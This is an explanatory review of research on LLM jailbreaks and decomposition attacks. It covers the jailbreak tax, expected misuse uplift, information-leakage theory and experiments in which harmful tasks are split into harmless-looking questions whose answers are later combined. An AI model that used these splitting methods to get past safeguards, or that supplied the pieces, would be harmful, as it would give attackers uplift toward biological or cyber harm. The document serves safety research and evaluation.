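### Longer tasks

Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test closer to real work. They had Opus 4.6 work as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, taking many steps, using tools and handing parts of the work to other copies of itself. They used a version without refusal training so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine of the jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice tests.

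The jailbreak tax may therefore remain substantial for long tasks even where it has almost disappeared for single questions. But the evidence is limited, because there were only 30 tasks and the relative loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The researchers also adapted jailbreaks written for single questions, and they acknowledge that better adaptations might preserve more of the model's ability.

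### Why fewer failures can mean more expected harm

More capable models usually resist jailbreaks better, but they can also do more once a jailbreak succeeds. A simple calculation combines the two effects by multiplying the chance that a jailbreak succeeds, the share of harmful tasks that the model could complete without safeguards, and the share of that ability that survives the jailbreak. In this example, the retained shares are close to those measured for Haiku 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, and the other numbers are invented:

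- Older model: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.67 = 0.134
- Newer model: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.166

In 1,000 attempts, attackers would complete about 134 harmful tasks with the older model and 166 with the newer one, even though jailbreaks succeed half as often on the newer model. This is because the newer model has a smaller jailbreak tax, retaining 92% of its ability compared with the older model's 67%. If it also retained only 67%, attackers would complete about 121 tasks with it, and it would be the safer of the two. At 92%, its developer would have to cut the chance of a successful jailbreak to about 16% to match the older model.

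The calculation treats every completed task as equally harmful and leaves out what attackers could do without the model. Suppose they could already complete 30% of the tasks on their own, and that both models can do those tasks too. A jailbroken older model completes 33.5% (0.50 × 0.67), so it adds 3.5 percentage points. A jailbroken newer model completes 82.8% and adds 52.8 points. Multiplying these gains by the chance of a successful jailbreak gives an expected misuse uplift of 1.4 points for the older model and 10.6 for the newer one, more than seven times as much.

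A draft scale from Anthropic for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity similarly compares what an attacker gains from a jailbreak with what existing tools already offer. It also rates how many kinds of task the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can find it. The rating for what an attacker gains is lower if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, so a large jailbreak tax makes a jailbreak less severe.

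The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. One that let a model find the flaw today would get the lowest rating, because ordinary security scanners already detect it.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of leading models not rely on a meaningful jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already listed publicly available universal jailbreaks that preserve a model's capability among the developments it monitors, because they could undermine assumptions behind its argument that its safeguards are sufficient.

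## Why can harmless answers add up to a harmful one?

Someone who splits a task into harmless-looking questions doesn't need a jailbreak, so the target model answers with its full ability. None of the answers has to contain the harmful conclusion, because the person can draw it from them afterwards. Researchers have proved several results about how much a set of answers can reveal and what a provider would have to give up to limit that. A theorem from August 2026 also relates the risk to how closely a model imitates its training data. It comes closest to a theory of why better models might reveal more, but it supports that conclusion less than it first appears to.

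### What a filter can check

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe a filter as a rule based on a set P of permitted texts. The filter passes on any text in P unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The provider can define P by form, for example by excluding texts that contain a listed insult, or by meaning, for example by excluding texts that explain how to commit a crime.

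The researchers prove two limits on filters that judge meaning. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it behaves in a permitted way, so a filter can't recognise all harmful programs. Filters also fail in principle if the user and the model share a cipher that the filter doesn't know. Any innocent text might then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that sees only the output would have to permit everything or nothing.

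Both results describe worst cases. Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the result about codes assumes a model that follows any coding instructions without error. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that attackers may not reliably find the programs that a filter can't classify. But they expect that attackers could reliably combine harmless pieces into a harmful answer.

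Their argument about combining treats a harmful text w as a set of pieces, e₁ to eₙ, that a structure S puts together:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

A filter can check whether each piece is in P, but if the pieces come from separate conversations, it has no access to the other pieces or the structure. Restricting the model to a list of approved answers wouldn't solve this problem either, because the provider would also have to approve combinations of answers, and a list of 1,000 answers contains more than 8 trillion different sets of five.

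However, the user has to know how to combine the answers, and a user who knows that may learn little from the model. For example, a user could assemble any harmful text by asking for one letter at a time, and no provider could forbid letters. But someone who asks for the right letters in the right order already knows the text, so they learn nothing from the model. We therefore need to know how much the user learned from harmless answers to judge whether they add up to a harmful one.

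### Forcing a text or inferring a conclusion

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., ICLR 2025) provides such a measure. It distinguishes a security adversary, who tries to force a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who tries to infer a forbidden conclusion.

Each question has a set of forbidden outputs, and a security adversary scores 1 if the model's reply is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The model is secure if an adversary never scores 1 on any question. Jailbreakers are security adversaries, and the attack success rate is the average of their scores.

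An inferential adversary succeeds to the extent that the model's replies make them more confident in a forbidden answer. The provider can't check replies against a list of forbidden ones, because a reply that reveals nothing to one person may give another the full answer.

Carla's promise protected the secret against a security adversary, but not against Ben's questions about parking. Glukhov and colleagues warn that robustness to jailbreaks can therefore give a false sense of safety.

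### Measuring information leakage

They define the information leakage of a conversation as

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before is the adversary's confidence in the correct forbidden answer before the conversation, and p_after is their confidence afterwards. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

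Suppose Ben has narrowed the venue down to four restaurants that seem equally likely, so his confidence in the right one is 0.25. After he talks to Carla, it rises to 0.9. The leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15 nats.

The logarithm alone would be a more familiar measure, but it depends only on the ratio between the two levels of confidence. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would then count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. In the first case, however, the adversary still thinks the correct answer has less than a 1% chance of being right, and would hardly act on it. Multiplying by p_after reduces this case to almost nothing:

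| Confidence before | Confidence after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.17 |

Someone who was already 90% sure gains little from the conversation, even if they end up surer than anyone else in the table. Like misuse uplift, leakage measures that gain. It is negative if the answers mislead the adversary. It doesn't reflect how much harm the conclusion could do, so 1 nat about a party counts the same as 1 nat about a weapon.

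Because of this weighting, scoring answers one at a time can understate how much a conversation leaks. In the original story, Ben began with twelve restaurants, and Carla's answers cut these to five, then two, then one. Scored separately, the three answers leak 0.18, 0.46 and 0.69 nats, for a total of 1.33. Scored as a whole, the conversation leaks 2.48 nats, because it took Ben from a confidence of 1/12 to certainty. The first answer contributes much more to this result than its own score indicates, because Ben was still unsure when he heard it.

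The discrepancy disappears on average. The paper's theorems concern expected leakage, which averages over the model's possible replies and adds up the leakage for every forbidden answer. The expected leakages from each reply sum to the total, as long as each reply is scored in light of the earlier ones. Unlike mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, expected leakage ignores what the adversary learns about permitted answers, because a provider has no reason to worry about a user becoming certain of something harmless.

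### Leaks that nobody asked for

A model can leak a secret even in reply to an unrelated request. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but a guesser choosing between two words could often tell from the story which one was the secret. Models that tried to hide the word could also give it away by avoiding anything connected with it.

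Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no leakage in this test, but in two model families, leakage reached 83% to 84% in models with 12 billion or more. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also found that harmless outputs carry information about a secret that the model correctly refuses to state. The effect of size shows that a larger model can give away more without breaking its instructions. It isn't evidence that broader knowledge causes leaks, because in both cases the secret was in the text the model had been given, not in what it had learned from training.

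### A limit over many questions

A provider might want to guarantee that the expected leakage stays below some limit, whatever the adversary believed beforehand and whichever questions they ask. Checking every possible combination of questions would be hopeless. Glukhov and colleagues instead limit the expected leakage of each answer to an amount ε and prove a bound on the total for k questions:

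total leakage ≤ k × ε + D

The dependence term, D, measures how much each answer after the first has in common with the earlier ones, beyond what the forbidden conclusion explains. If D is zero and each answer may leak up to 0.01 nats, then 50 answers can leak at most 0.5 nats in total.

D is zero if the secret alone determines every answer, or if the answers are independent of one another once the secret is known. Ordinary facts often satisfy neither condition. Suppose Ben is new in town and the twelve restaurants are on different streets. Carla tells him that the party is next door to the cinema. He doesn't know where the cinema is, so his confidence in each restaurant stays at 1/12. On another day he asks her where the cinema is, and she says it is in Mill Lane. He couldn't have learned anything about the venue from that answer alone either, but he can identify it from the two answers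 together.

Each answer leaked zero nats, so k × ε is zero and D must account for all 2.48 nats. Limiting what each answer leaks gives no protection here. Much of a language model's usefulness comes from its ability to supply linking facts like the location of the cinema, so a provider can't assume that D is small.

A provider could protect the secret by assuming that the adversary might already know where the cinema is. It would then block the remark about the cinema next door, because that remark would exceed the limit on its own. The guarantee is meant to cover a set of possible adversaries with different beliefs. But the more background knowledge the provider allows for, the more answers come close to the limit, including answers that would reveal nothing to most people.

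The bound can also overstate the leakage. If Ben asks the same question ten times and gets the same answer each time, he learns nothing after the first reply, but the bound still rises by ε each time. *Bits Leaked per Query* instead gives the minimum number of questions an attacker needs, which is about 300 for a 5% error rate and a leak of 0.01 nats per answer.

### Answering only at random

To show that a provider could enforce a limit on each answer, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which chance partly determines the response and so protects the people who take part. The provider passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. They set

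t = ε / L

where L is the largest expected leakage that any single question could produce without the defence. If L is already below ε, the model can always answer. The proof is short. An empty reply leaks nothing because it comes at random, so the expected leakage is at most t × L, which equals ε. An ordinary refusal lacks this property. If Carla answered every question except the one about parking, her silence would tell Ben that parking mattered.

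With a limit of 0.01 nats per answer and a worst case of 0.5, t is 0.02, so the model answers 2% of the time. If an empty reply is useless to an honest user, the model keeps only 2% of its usefulness wherever the provider applies the defence.

Even so, someone who asked the same question 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows 100 questions to leak up to 1 nat in total, twice the worst case for one unrestricted answer. To keep the total over 50 questions down to 0.01 nats, the provider would have to limit each answer to 0.0002 nats, and the model would answer only one question in 2,500. This calculation also assumes that D is zero.

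The formula shows one way broader knowledge could make a safeguard more restrictive. If a model learned enough to raise the worst case from 0.5 to 1 nat, its provider would have to halve the rate of answers, from 2% to 1%, to keep the same guarantee. But extra knowledge with no bearing on any harmful question would leave L, and therefore t, unchanged.

No company could sell a model that ignored 98% of questions. Applying the defence only to dangerous subjects would keep the model more useful, but the provider would have to recognise which harmless-looking questions belong to those subjects. Providers also can't currently calculate L, because it depends on the worst possible question from the worst possible adversary. The defence is mainly useful for proving that the guarantee is achievable and showing how much usefulness a model loses to achieve it.

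### The general trade-off

A cleverer defence than random silence might cost less. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every defence of this type, on the assumption that honest users also want information. If U is the expected information that an honest user gains about their own question, then

U ≤ ε + H + B

H is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if someone already knew the answer to the harmful question. B is how much the adversary learns about permitted answers from the model's reply. The inequality has to hold for every harmful question and every adversary under consideration, so the pair with the smallest H + B sets the limit.

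Suppose a baker called Dora has to deliver the cake for Ben's party. She needs to know the venue, which is exactly what Ben mustn't find out. Knowing the venue would fully answer her question, so H is zero. If every restaurant's name counts as a forbidden answer, B is also zero. With ε at 0.01, Dora can learn at most 0.01 nats of the 2.48 she needs, whatever defence is used.

The theorem imposes no real restriction if someone asks Carla when the library opens. Knowing the venue of the party wouldn't help to answer that question, so H is as large as the person's own uncertainty. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind inevitably reduce usefulness, but under the theorem the loss falls on people whose questions overlap with harmful ones. How much of biology or computer security overlaps in this way is a factual question that the theorem doesn't settle.

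The proof makes other assumptions that real systems may not meet. It treats people's beliefs as probabilities that correctly reflect how the model behaves. It counts only information as useful, so it doesn't cover someone who wants a model to polish a letter whose contents they already know. It also assumes that the defence treats Ben and Dora alike. If Carla could verify that Dora was the baker, she could give Dora the address without telling Ben anything. In *Position*, Glukhov and colleagues propose similar access controls, which let trusted users receive answers that others can't. The provider then has to decide whom to trust, and a trusted user can still pass the information on.

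Current models also leak more than the trade-off requires. *SNEAK* (2026) scored short messages for how useful they were and how much of a secret they revealed. Several models wrote messages that scored almost the maximum for usefulness but leaked heavily. People wrote useful messages that leaked substantially less. No model consistently wrote messages that were useful and leaked little. At least in this harmless setting, developers could therefore reduce leakage a good deal before giving up usefulness.

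### The parallel with data privacy

Privacy research has been through a similar change. Organisations that published data about individuals used to remove names and other direct identifiers, and assumed that this made people anonymous. But details that each look harmless, like Carla's answers, may fit only one person when combined. Anyone who knows a person's postcode, date of birth and occupation from elsewhere, for example, may be able to find that person's record.

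Researchers responded with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. The organisation meets the limit by adding a controlled amount of random noise. Glukhov and colleagues hope AI safety will make the same shift, from judging individual outputs to limiting what someone can work out from all of them.

Adding noise may reduce the usefulness of a language model more than that of published statistics, however. A health agency that adds noise to a million records can still publish an accurate average, because the errors largely cancel out. Its users want to know about the population, and the noise protects information about individuals. Someone who asks a language model for a fact usually wants that specific fact, so noise that hides it from Ben also hides it from Dora.

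### Composed risk and training loss

None of these results depends on how well a model has learned its training data. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this into account in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. They consider someone who asks a model k permitted questions in separate conversations and then combines the answers by a fixed procedure. The composed risk is the probability that the combined result falls into a forbidden set.

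They compare the real model with an ideal imitator, which would give each answer to a question exactly as often as the training data imply. If 60% of the answers the data support for some question were correct, the ideal imitator would be correct 60% of the time. Training pushes a model towards this ideal by reducing its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to an answer drawn from the ideal imitator. Even the ideal imitator has some loss, because the answers in the data vary. A model's loss above that minimum is its excess loss, Δ.

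The theorem limits the difference between the real model's composed risk, R, and the ideal imitator's, R*:

|R − R*| ≤ √((Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / 2)

Each Δ is the excess loss on one of the questions. With five questions and an excess loss of 0.002 nats on each, the sum is 0.01, half of that is 0.005, and the square root of that is about 0.07. If combining the ideal imitator's answers produced something forbidden 30% of the time, combining the real model's answers would do so between 23% and 37% of the time.

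### The proof

The excess loss on a question equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal imitator's. It is the average of ln(ideal probability / model probability) over answers drawn from the ideal imitator. The proof then has three steps.

1. **Divergences add.** The answers come from separate conversations, so each one is independent of the others once the questions are fixed. The probability of a whole set of answers is the product of their individual probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the divergence for the whole set is the sum of the k separate divergences.

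2. **Pinsker's inequality turns divergence into a difference in probability.** If the divergence between two distributions is K, then no event can be more than √(K / 2) more likely under one than under the other.

3. **Combining the answers can't increase the difference.** A fixed procedure always produces the same result from the same answers. The result is therefore forbidden exactly when the answers belong to certain sets, and "the answers belong to one of those sets" is an event to which Pinsker's inequality applies. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the general rule that processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

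These steps cover one fixed list of questions. For questions drawn at random, the difference in risk is at most the average of the square roots. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the theorem follows.

A quiz with invented numbers shows how the bound works in practice. The ideal imitator answers each of five questions correctly 60% of the time, and the real model does so 50% of the time. The divergence for one question is

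0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.020

Pinsker's inequality therefore allows a difference of 10.03 percentage points on one question. The true difference is 10, so the bound is almost exact. Suppose the combined result is only useful if all five answers are correct. The ideal imitator gets all five right 7.8% of the time and the real model 3.1%, a difference of 4.7 points. The theorem allows a difference of up to 22 points because it must hold for every way of combining the answers, including ways that would magnify small differences much more than this one does.

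### When the bound becomes empty

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once it reaches 1. This happens when the excess losses add up to 2 nats, or an average of 0.4 nats for each of five answers.

The theorem's allowance covers the loss on a whole answer, whereas researchers commonly report loss per token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. An answer's excess loss is the sum of its tokens' excess losses, so for answers of 100 tokens, the bound is uninformative unless the excess stays below 0.004 nats per token. At that level, the model would typically give each token more than 99.6% of the probability that the ideal imitator gives it. The example with a difference of 0.07 would require an excess of 0.00002 nats per token. Both requirements become stricter for longer answers.

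A different inequality avoids the emptiness, though it hardly makes the bound more useful. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a paper on statistics, points out that Pinsker's inequality gives no information from 2 nats upwards and lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as an alternative:

difference in probability ≤ √(1 − e^(−K))

This always stays below 1. At 2 nats it is 0.93, so the real model's composed risk could still be as low as zero unless the ideal imitator's risk is above 93%.

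Liao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on composed risk that doesn't involve the ideal imitator. If the whole process of answering and combining gives a particular forbidden text a loss of ℓ nats, the composed risk is at least e^(−ℓ), because the probability of producing something forbidden can't be smaller than the probability of producing that one text. The limit rises as the loss falls, but for a text of 100 tokens with a loss of 1 nat per token, it is only e^(−100), which is practically zero. Averaging over many forbidden texts can raise the limit, though someone would first have to describe a large enough share of them.

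### Risk need not rise

Even where the bound isn't empty, it only keeps the real model's risk within a certain distance of the ideal imitator's, above or below, so it doesn't imply that composed risk rises as models improve. Suppose the ideal imitator's risk is 30%, and the bound is 25 points for a small model and 7 points for a large one. The small model's risk could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, and the large model's from 23% to 37%. Risk could therefore rise from 10% to 30% with size, or fall from 50% to 30%. Liao and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that risk must increase with size, or that risk appears where the training data lack the ingredients.

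An argument for a rise must also assume that smaller models start out below the ideal imitator, which the proof doesn't show. This assumption is plausible for technical tasks, since a poor imitator usually makes mistakes and mistakes tend to spoil the combined result.

The argument also depends on the model's excess loss on the specific questions in a split task. Liao and colleagues assume that larger models have no more excess loss than smaller ones, averaged over permitted questions, but a split task may consist of questions about rare subjects, where a model can remain a poor imitator even as its average improves. The theorem also assumes that the list of questions is fixed in advance. If a person chose each question in response to the previous answer, the proof would have to cover the questions they might go on to ask.

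### Refusal training changes the comparison

The ideal imitator reproduces the training data, but companies use post-training to move the models they offer customers away from that data, most obviously by training them to refuse. A model that refuses a third of questions at random, and otherwise copies an ideal imitator that never refuses, has an excess loss of −ln(2/3), or about 0.41 nats per answer. That is already enough to make the bound empty for five answers. A model that refused every question would have an infinite excess loss.

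These are the cases in which a safeguard might be working. If all five answers are necessary, a model that refuses a third of the questions provides the full set only 13% of the time, and its composed risk falls to 13% of the ideal imitator's. The theorem is consistent with this reduction but can't be used to predict it. Post-training can also raise the composed risk above R*. Training data contain many wrong and incomplete answers, which an ideal imitator would reproduce, so a developer who trains a model to be more accurate than its data may make it riskier than the ideal imitator.

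The theorem therefore fits a model best just after pre-training, before its developer has added any safeguards.

### More knowledge means a different comparison

The theorem also holds the training data fixed and compares how closely models imitate it, which is only part of what people mean by broader knowledge. Adding a library of textbooks to the training data changes the ideal imitator, and so can change R*. The composed risk might rise if the books contain missing pieces, or stay the same if they are about medieval poetry. The theorem gives no way to calculate R* for either set of data.

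The cinema example suggests why R* might rise with the breadth of the data. The remark about the cinema next door was useless to Ben until Carla could also tell him where the cinema was, and each new fact can likewise give significance to facts that were harmless before. With n facts there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. But most pairs are unrelated, and counting them doesn't show how many are dangerous. Only experiments with models of different sizes, like those Liao and colleagues ran, can show whether the answers of larger models combine into something more useful.

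## Do more capable models give away more when a task is split?

More capable models often give away more when a task is split, but not always. When researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the model, larger models' answers usually added up to more than those of smaller models from the same family. In comparisons between different companies' models, the success of splitting a task depends more on how often a model refuses than on how capable it is. No study has yet changed what a full-sized model knows while keeping its other abilities the same, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

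### What a test of uplift needs

Misuse uplift is how much the target model adds to an attacker's own success, so a test can show large uplift only if the attacker would fail most of it alone. When Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on HarmBench's requests about cybercrime and chemical and biological harm, most models scored above 80%, including weak ones. An attacker who already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points, however much the target model knows. The problem with WMDP is that safeguarded models rarely refuse its questions, so an attacker would have no reason to split them.

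Brown and colleagues therefore set three conditions for each question. A weak model without safeguards must fail it, a strong model with safeguards must refuse it, and strong models that don't refuse must be able to answer it correctly. The last condition excludes impossible or badly written questions, on which help would not raise the score. The researchers used a language model to generate thousands of multiple-choice questions. About 1% met all three conditions, which left 50 questions in biology. The researchers also made 15 questions in cybersecurity.

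The selection of questions also affects the scores. Brown and colleagues counted a question as answerable if DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer, and they treated that answer as correct. If all three were wrong, a target model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They also used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to find questions that models refuse, which partly explains those two models' low scores on direct questions.

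### Success with direct and split questions

In the main experiment, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, divided each biology question and combined the target model's answers. It scored between 28% and 33% when it did every step itself, so the last column of this table subtracts a baseline of 30%:

| Target model | Asked directly | Split | Approximate uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
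| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 12 points |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 15 points |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 22 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% | 23 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% | 38 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 49 points |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% | 52 points |

GPT-5's score rises by 44 points when the questions are split, more than any other model's, but its uplift is only about 15 points over the roughly 30% the attacker could have scored without it. The rise is larger than the uplift because GPT-5 refuses almost every question when asked directly, and refusals earn nothing, so it starts far below the score that guessing would earn. o3-mini's score rises by only 4 points because it already answers most of the questions when asked directly, but its uplift is about 52 points.

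Guessing also makes the split scores look better than they are. If an attacker knows the answers to a share x of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, the expected score is

score = x + (1 − x) / 4

By this formula, the baseline of 30% corresponds to knowing about 7% of the answers. GPT-5's help raises the share known to 27%, and o3-mini's to 76%.

With only 50 questions, small differences between models, such as the one between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could easily be due to chance. The cybersecurity questions showed less uplift than the biology ones, partly because the target models refused fewer of them in the first place.

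### Refusals matter more than capability

The most capable models did not give the most help. GPT-5 is newer and stronger than GPT-4o and o3-mini, but attackers got less from it than from either. In the table, how readily a model answers predicts the attackers' success. The seven models rank in almost the same order by direct score as by split score, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

GPT-5 answered only 48% of the split questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, so refusal training evidently affects many of the pieces as well as the whole question. That limits what an attacker can collect, but if the pieces look harmless, students and researchers who ask similar questions may get refusals too. GPT-5's safeguards worked better against jailbreaks than against splitting. None of the four jailbreaks that Brown and colleagues tried on it scored above 19%.

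Splitting questions lowered accuracy on WMDP, whose questions GPT-4.1 answers directly. Presumably some information is lost when one model divides a question and reassembles the answers, much as a jailbreak can lower the quality of an answer. The drop also shows that splitting doesn't improve answers in general, so the gain on refused questions must come from what the target model contributes.

Multiple-choice questions test only a small part of what models can now do. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven models as agents on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, messaging and file storage. An agent succeeded only if it completed every required step, so it was unlikely to succeed by guessing. Six of the seven models refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, but at most 17% when given them in parts. Their success rates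 rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%.

The more capable models again did not complete the most split tasks. GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading records of the attempts, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. Refusals made up at most 32% of any model's failures, and in the rest the model tried the task but did not finish it. However, the researchers ran the largest models only once, and the next generation may not overthink.

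They also tested a weak model with its refusal training removed. It refused nothing but completed none of the tasks, so removing refusals was not enough. But they gave it only the whole tasks, and it might have completed some of the simpler parts. If so, subtracting its score of zero from the other models' success on split tasks would overstate their uplift.

The effect of harmless wording holds across companies' models. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more useful help when the parts of a task were framed as innocent.

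### Comparisons within two model families

Models from one family are easier to compare because the same developer usually trains them in similar ways. Liao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion. They also included two commercial models, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5.2.

The researchers started from 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields such as education, finance and healthcare. A model without refusal training split each goal into five neutral questions and later combined the answers. They changed only the target model, which answered each question separately in one to three sentences. Four other language models then compared two combined answers to the same goal, without knowing which target model had contributed to each, and chose the one that would help more. A target model won if at least three of the four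 preferred its version.

The larger models tended to win in both families. This was not because they refused less:

| Target model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
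| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |

The smallest model in each family answered most freely but contributed least, so the larger models' answers must have been more useful, or at least seemed so to the judges. This is the most direct evidence that harmless-looking answers from a larger model give away more when combined.

Refusals still mattered in the comparison between companies. DeepSeek-Chat fully refused 11% of the questions and did comparatively poorly in the pairwise contests. Each goal needed five answers, so if the refusals were spread evenly, DeepSeek-Chat would answer all five questions without a full refusal for only 56% of the goals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.2. Refusals probably cluster on the most suspicious goals, so more of the other goals would get all five answers.

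GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of partial refusals, which decline part of a request but still provide useful information. Suppose Ben asked Carla whether he should bring a coat to the party, and she replied, "I can't tell you anything about the party, but you can park right outside the restaurant." She would have recognised the problem and helped him anyway. Despite its partial refusals, GPT-5.2 remained competitive with the best models. Counting full and partial refusals together, it refused 21% of the questions and DeepSeek-Chat refused 16%, so a developer who measured safety by the total would wrongly rank GPT-5.2 as safer.

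### Can AI judges tell which answer helps more?

The result depends on the judges, who often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four chose the same winner for 81% of the goals, but all four did so for only 21%. If they had chosen at random, these figures would be 62.5% and 12.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.066 for this pair.

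This was the lowest agreement for any pair. Within each family, all four judges agreed more often when the two models differed more in size. They all chose the same winner for 75% of the goals when comparing the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest, and for 39% when comparing the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma3 models. In the Gemma3 comparison, neither model won three votes for 27% of the goals. Liao and colleagues left such goals out of the published win rates, so those rates make the winner's lead look more certain than it was.

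The four judges could also agree on a wrong choice, because a fluent but false answer may persuade all of them, and no human expert checked their choices. Liao and colleagues had AI judges score each combined answer separately, using Souly and colleagues' score, which can reward convincing but false answers. These scores ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size and both larger Gemma3 models above the smallest. But each judge gave the maximum score 69% to 90% of the time, so the scores are a poor measure of differences among the stronger models.

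### The attacker's own model

Success in splitting a task depends only partly on the target model's ability. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found early evidence that misuse of combined models generally increased with the capability of each model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that harmless answers from a more capable safeguarded model added more to an open-weight model's harmful capability.

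Brown and colleagues provide a clearer view of the attacker's side. They repeated their biology test with larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model that divides and combines | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 30% | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5's knowledge was the same in every row, but success with its help rose from 45% to 78% when the attacker used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instead of the 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-5's uplift fell from about 15 points to 10, because the larger Qwen model could already answer 68% of the questions alone. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5's help. A study that reported only the final success rate might suggest that GPT-5 had become more dangerous, even though its help added less.

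Llama-3.1-405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, which seems to contradict this, but its score without GPT-5 was low partly because it refused questions. An attacker could remove that refusal training, and the uplift would then probably be smaller. The set-up differed slightly between the first row and the others, so only the large differences are informative.

These results show that uplift depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. Brown and colleagues chose questions that a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't answer, but a larger model from the same family answered most of them. As the models that attackers can download improve, attackers may succeed at more harmful tasks while safeguarded models contribute a smaller share of that success.

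Liao and colleagues avoided this confusion by using the same dividing and combining model throughout. But they didn't measure how much that model could have done alone, so their results show differences between target models, not uplift. On the separate scale from 0 to 1, the combined answers averaged 0.98 with GPT-5.2 as the target model and 0.85 with Qwen3-0.6B, which contains far less information. The combining model had instructions to use only the answers it received, but it has 14 billion parameters and may have supplied some of the content itself. Alternatively, the judges may have been too generous.

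### Knowledge or general ability?

Even when only the target model changes, its knowledge and general ability change together. Qwen3-32B's answers may be easier to combine than Qwen3-0.6B's because the larger model holds more facts, or because it picks out the relevant details and explains them more clearly.

The format of the task suggests which ability matters. Liao and colleagues asked for factual answers of one to three sentences, which leave little room for reasoning, so knowledge probably explains much of the difference between their models. The agents that Kothamasu and colleagues studied had to operate databases and other software. Most of their failures were mistakes in carrying out the work, and knowing more facts would have prevented few of those mistakes.

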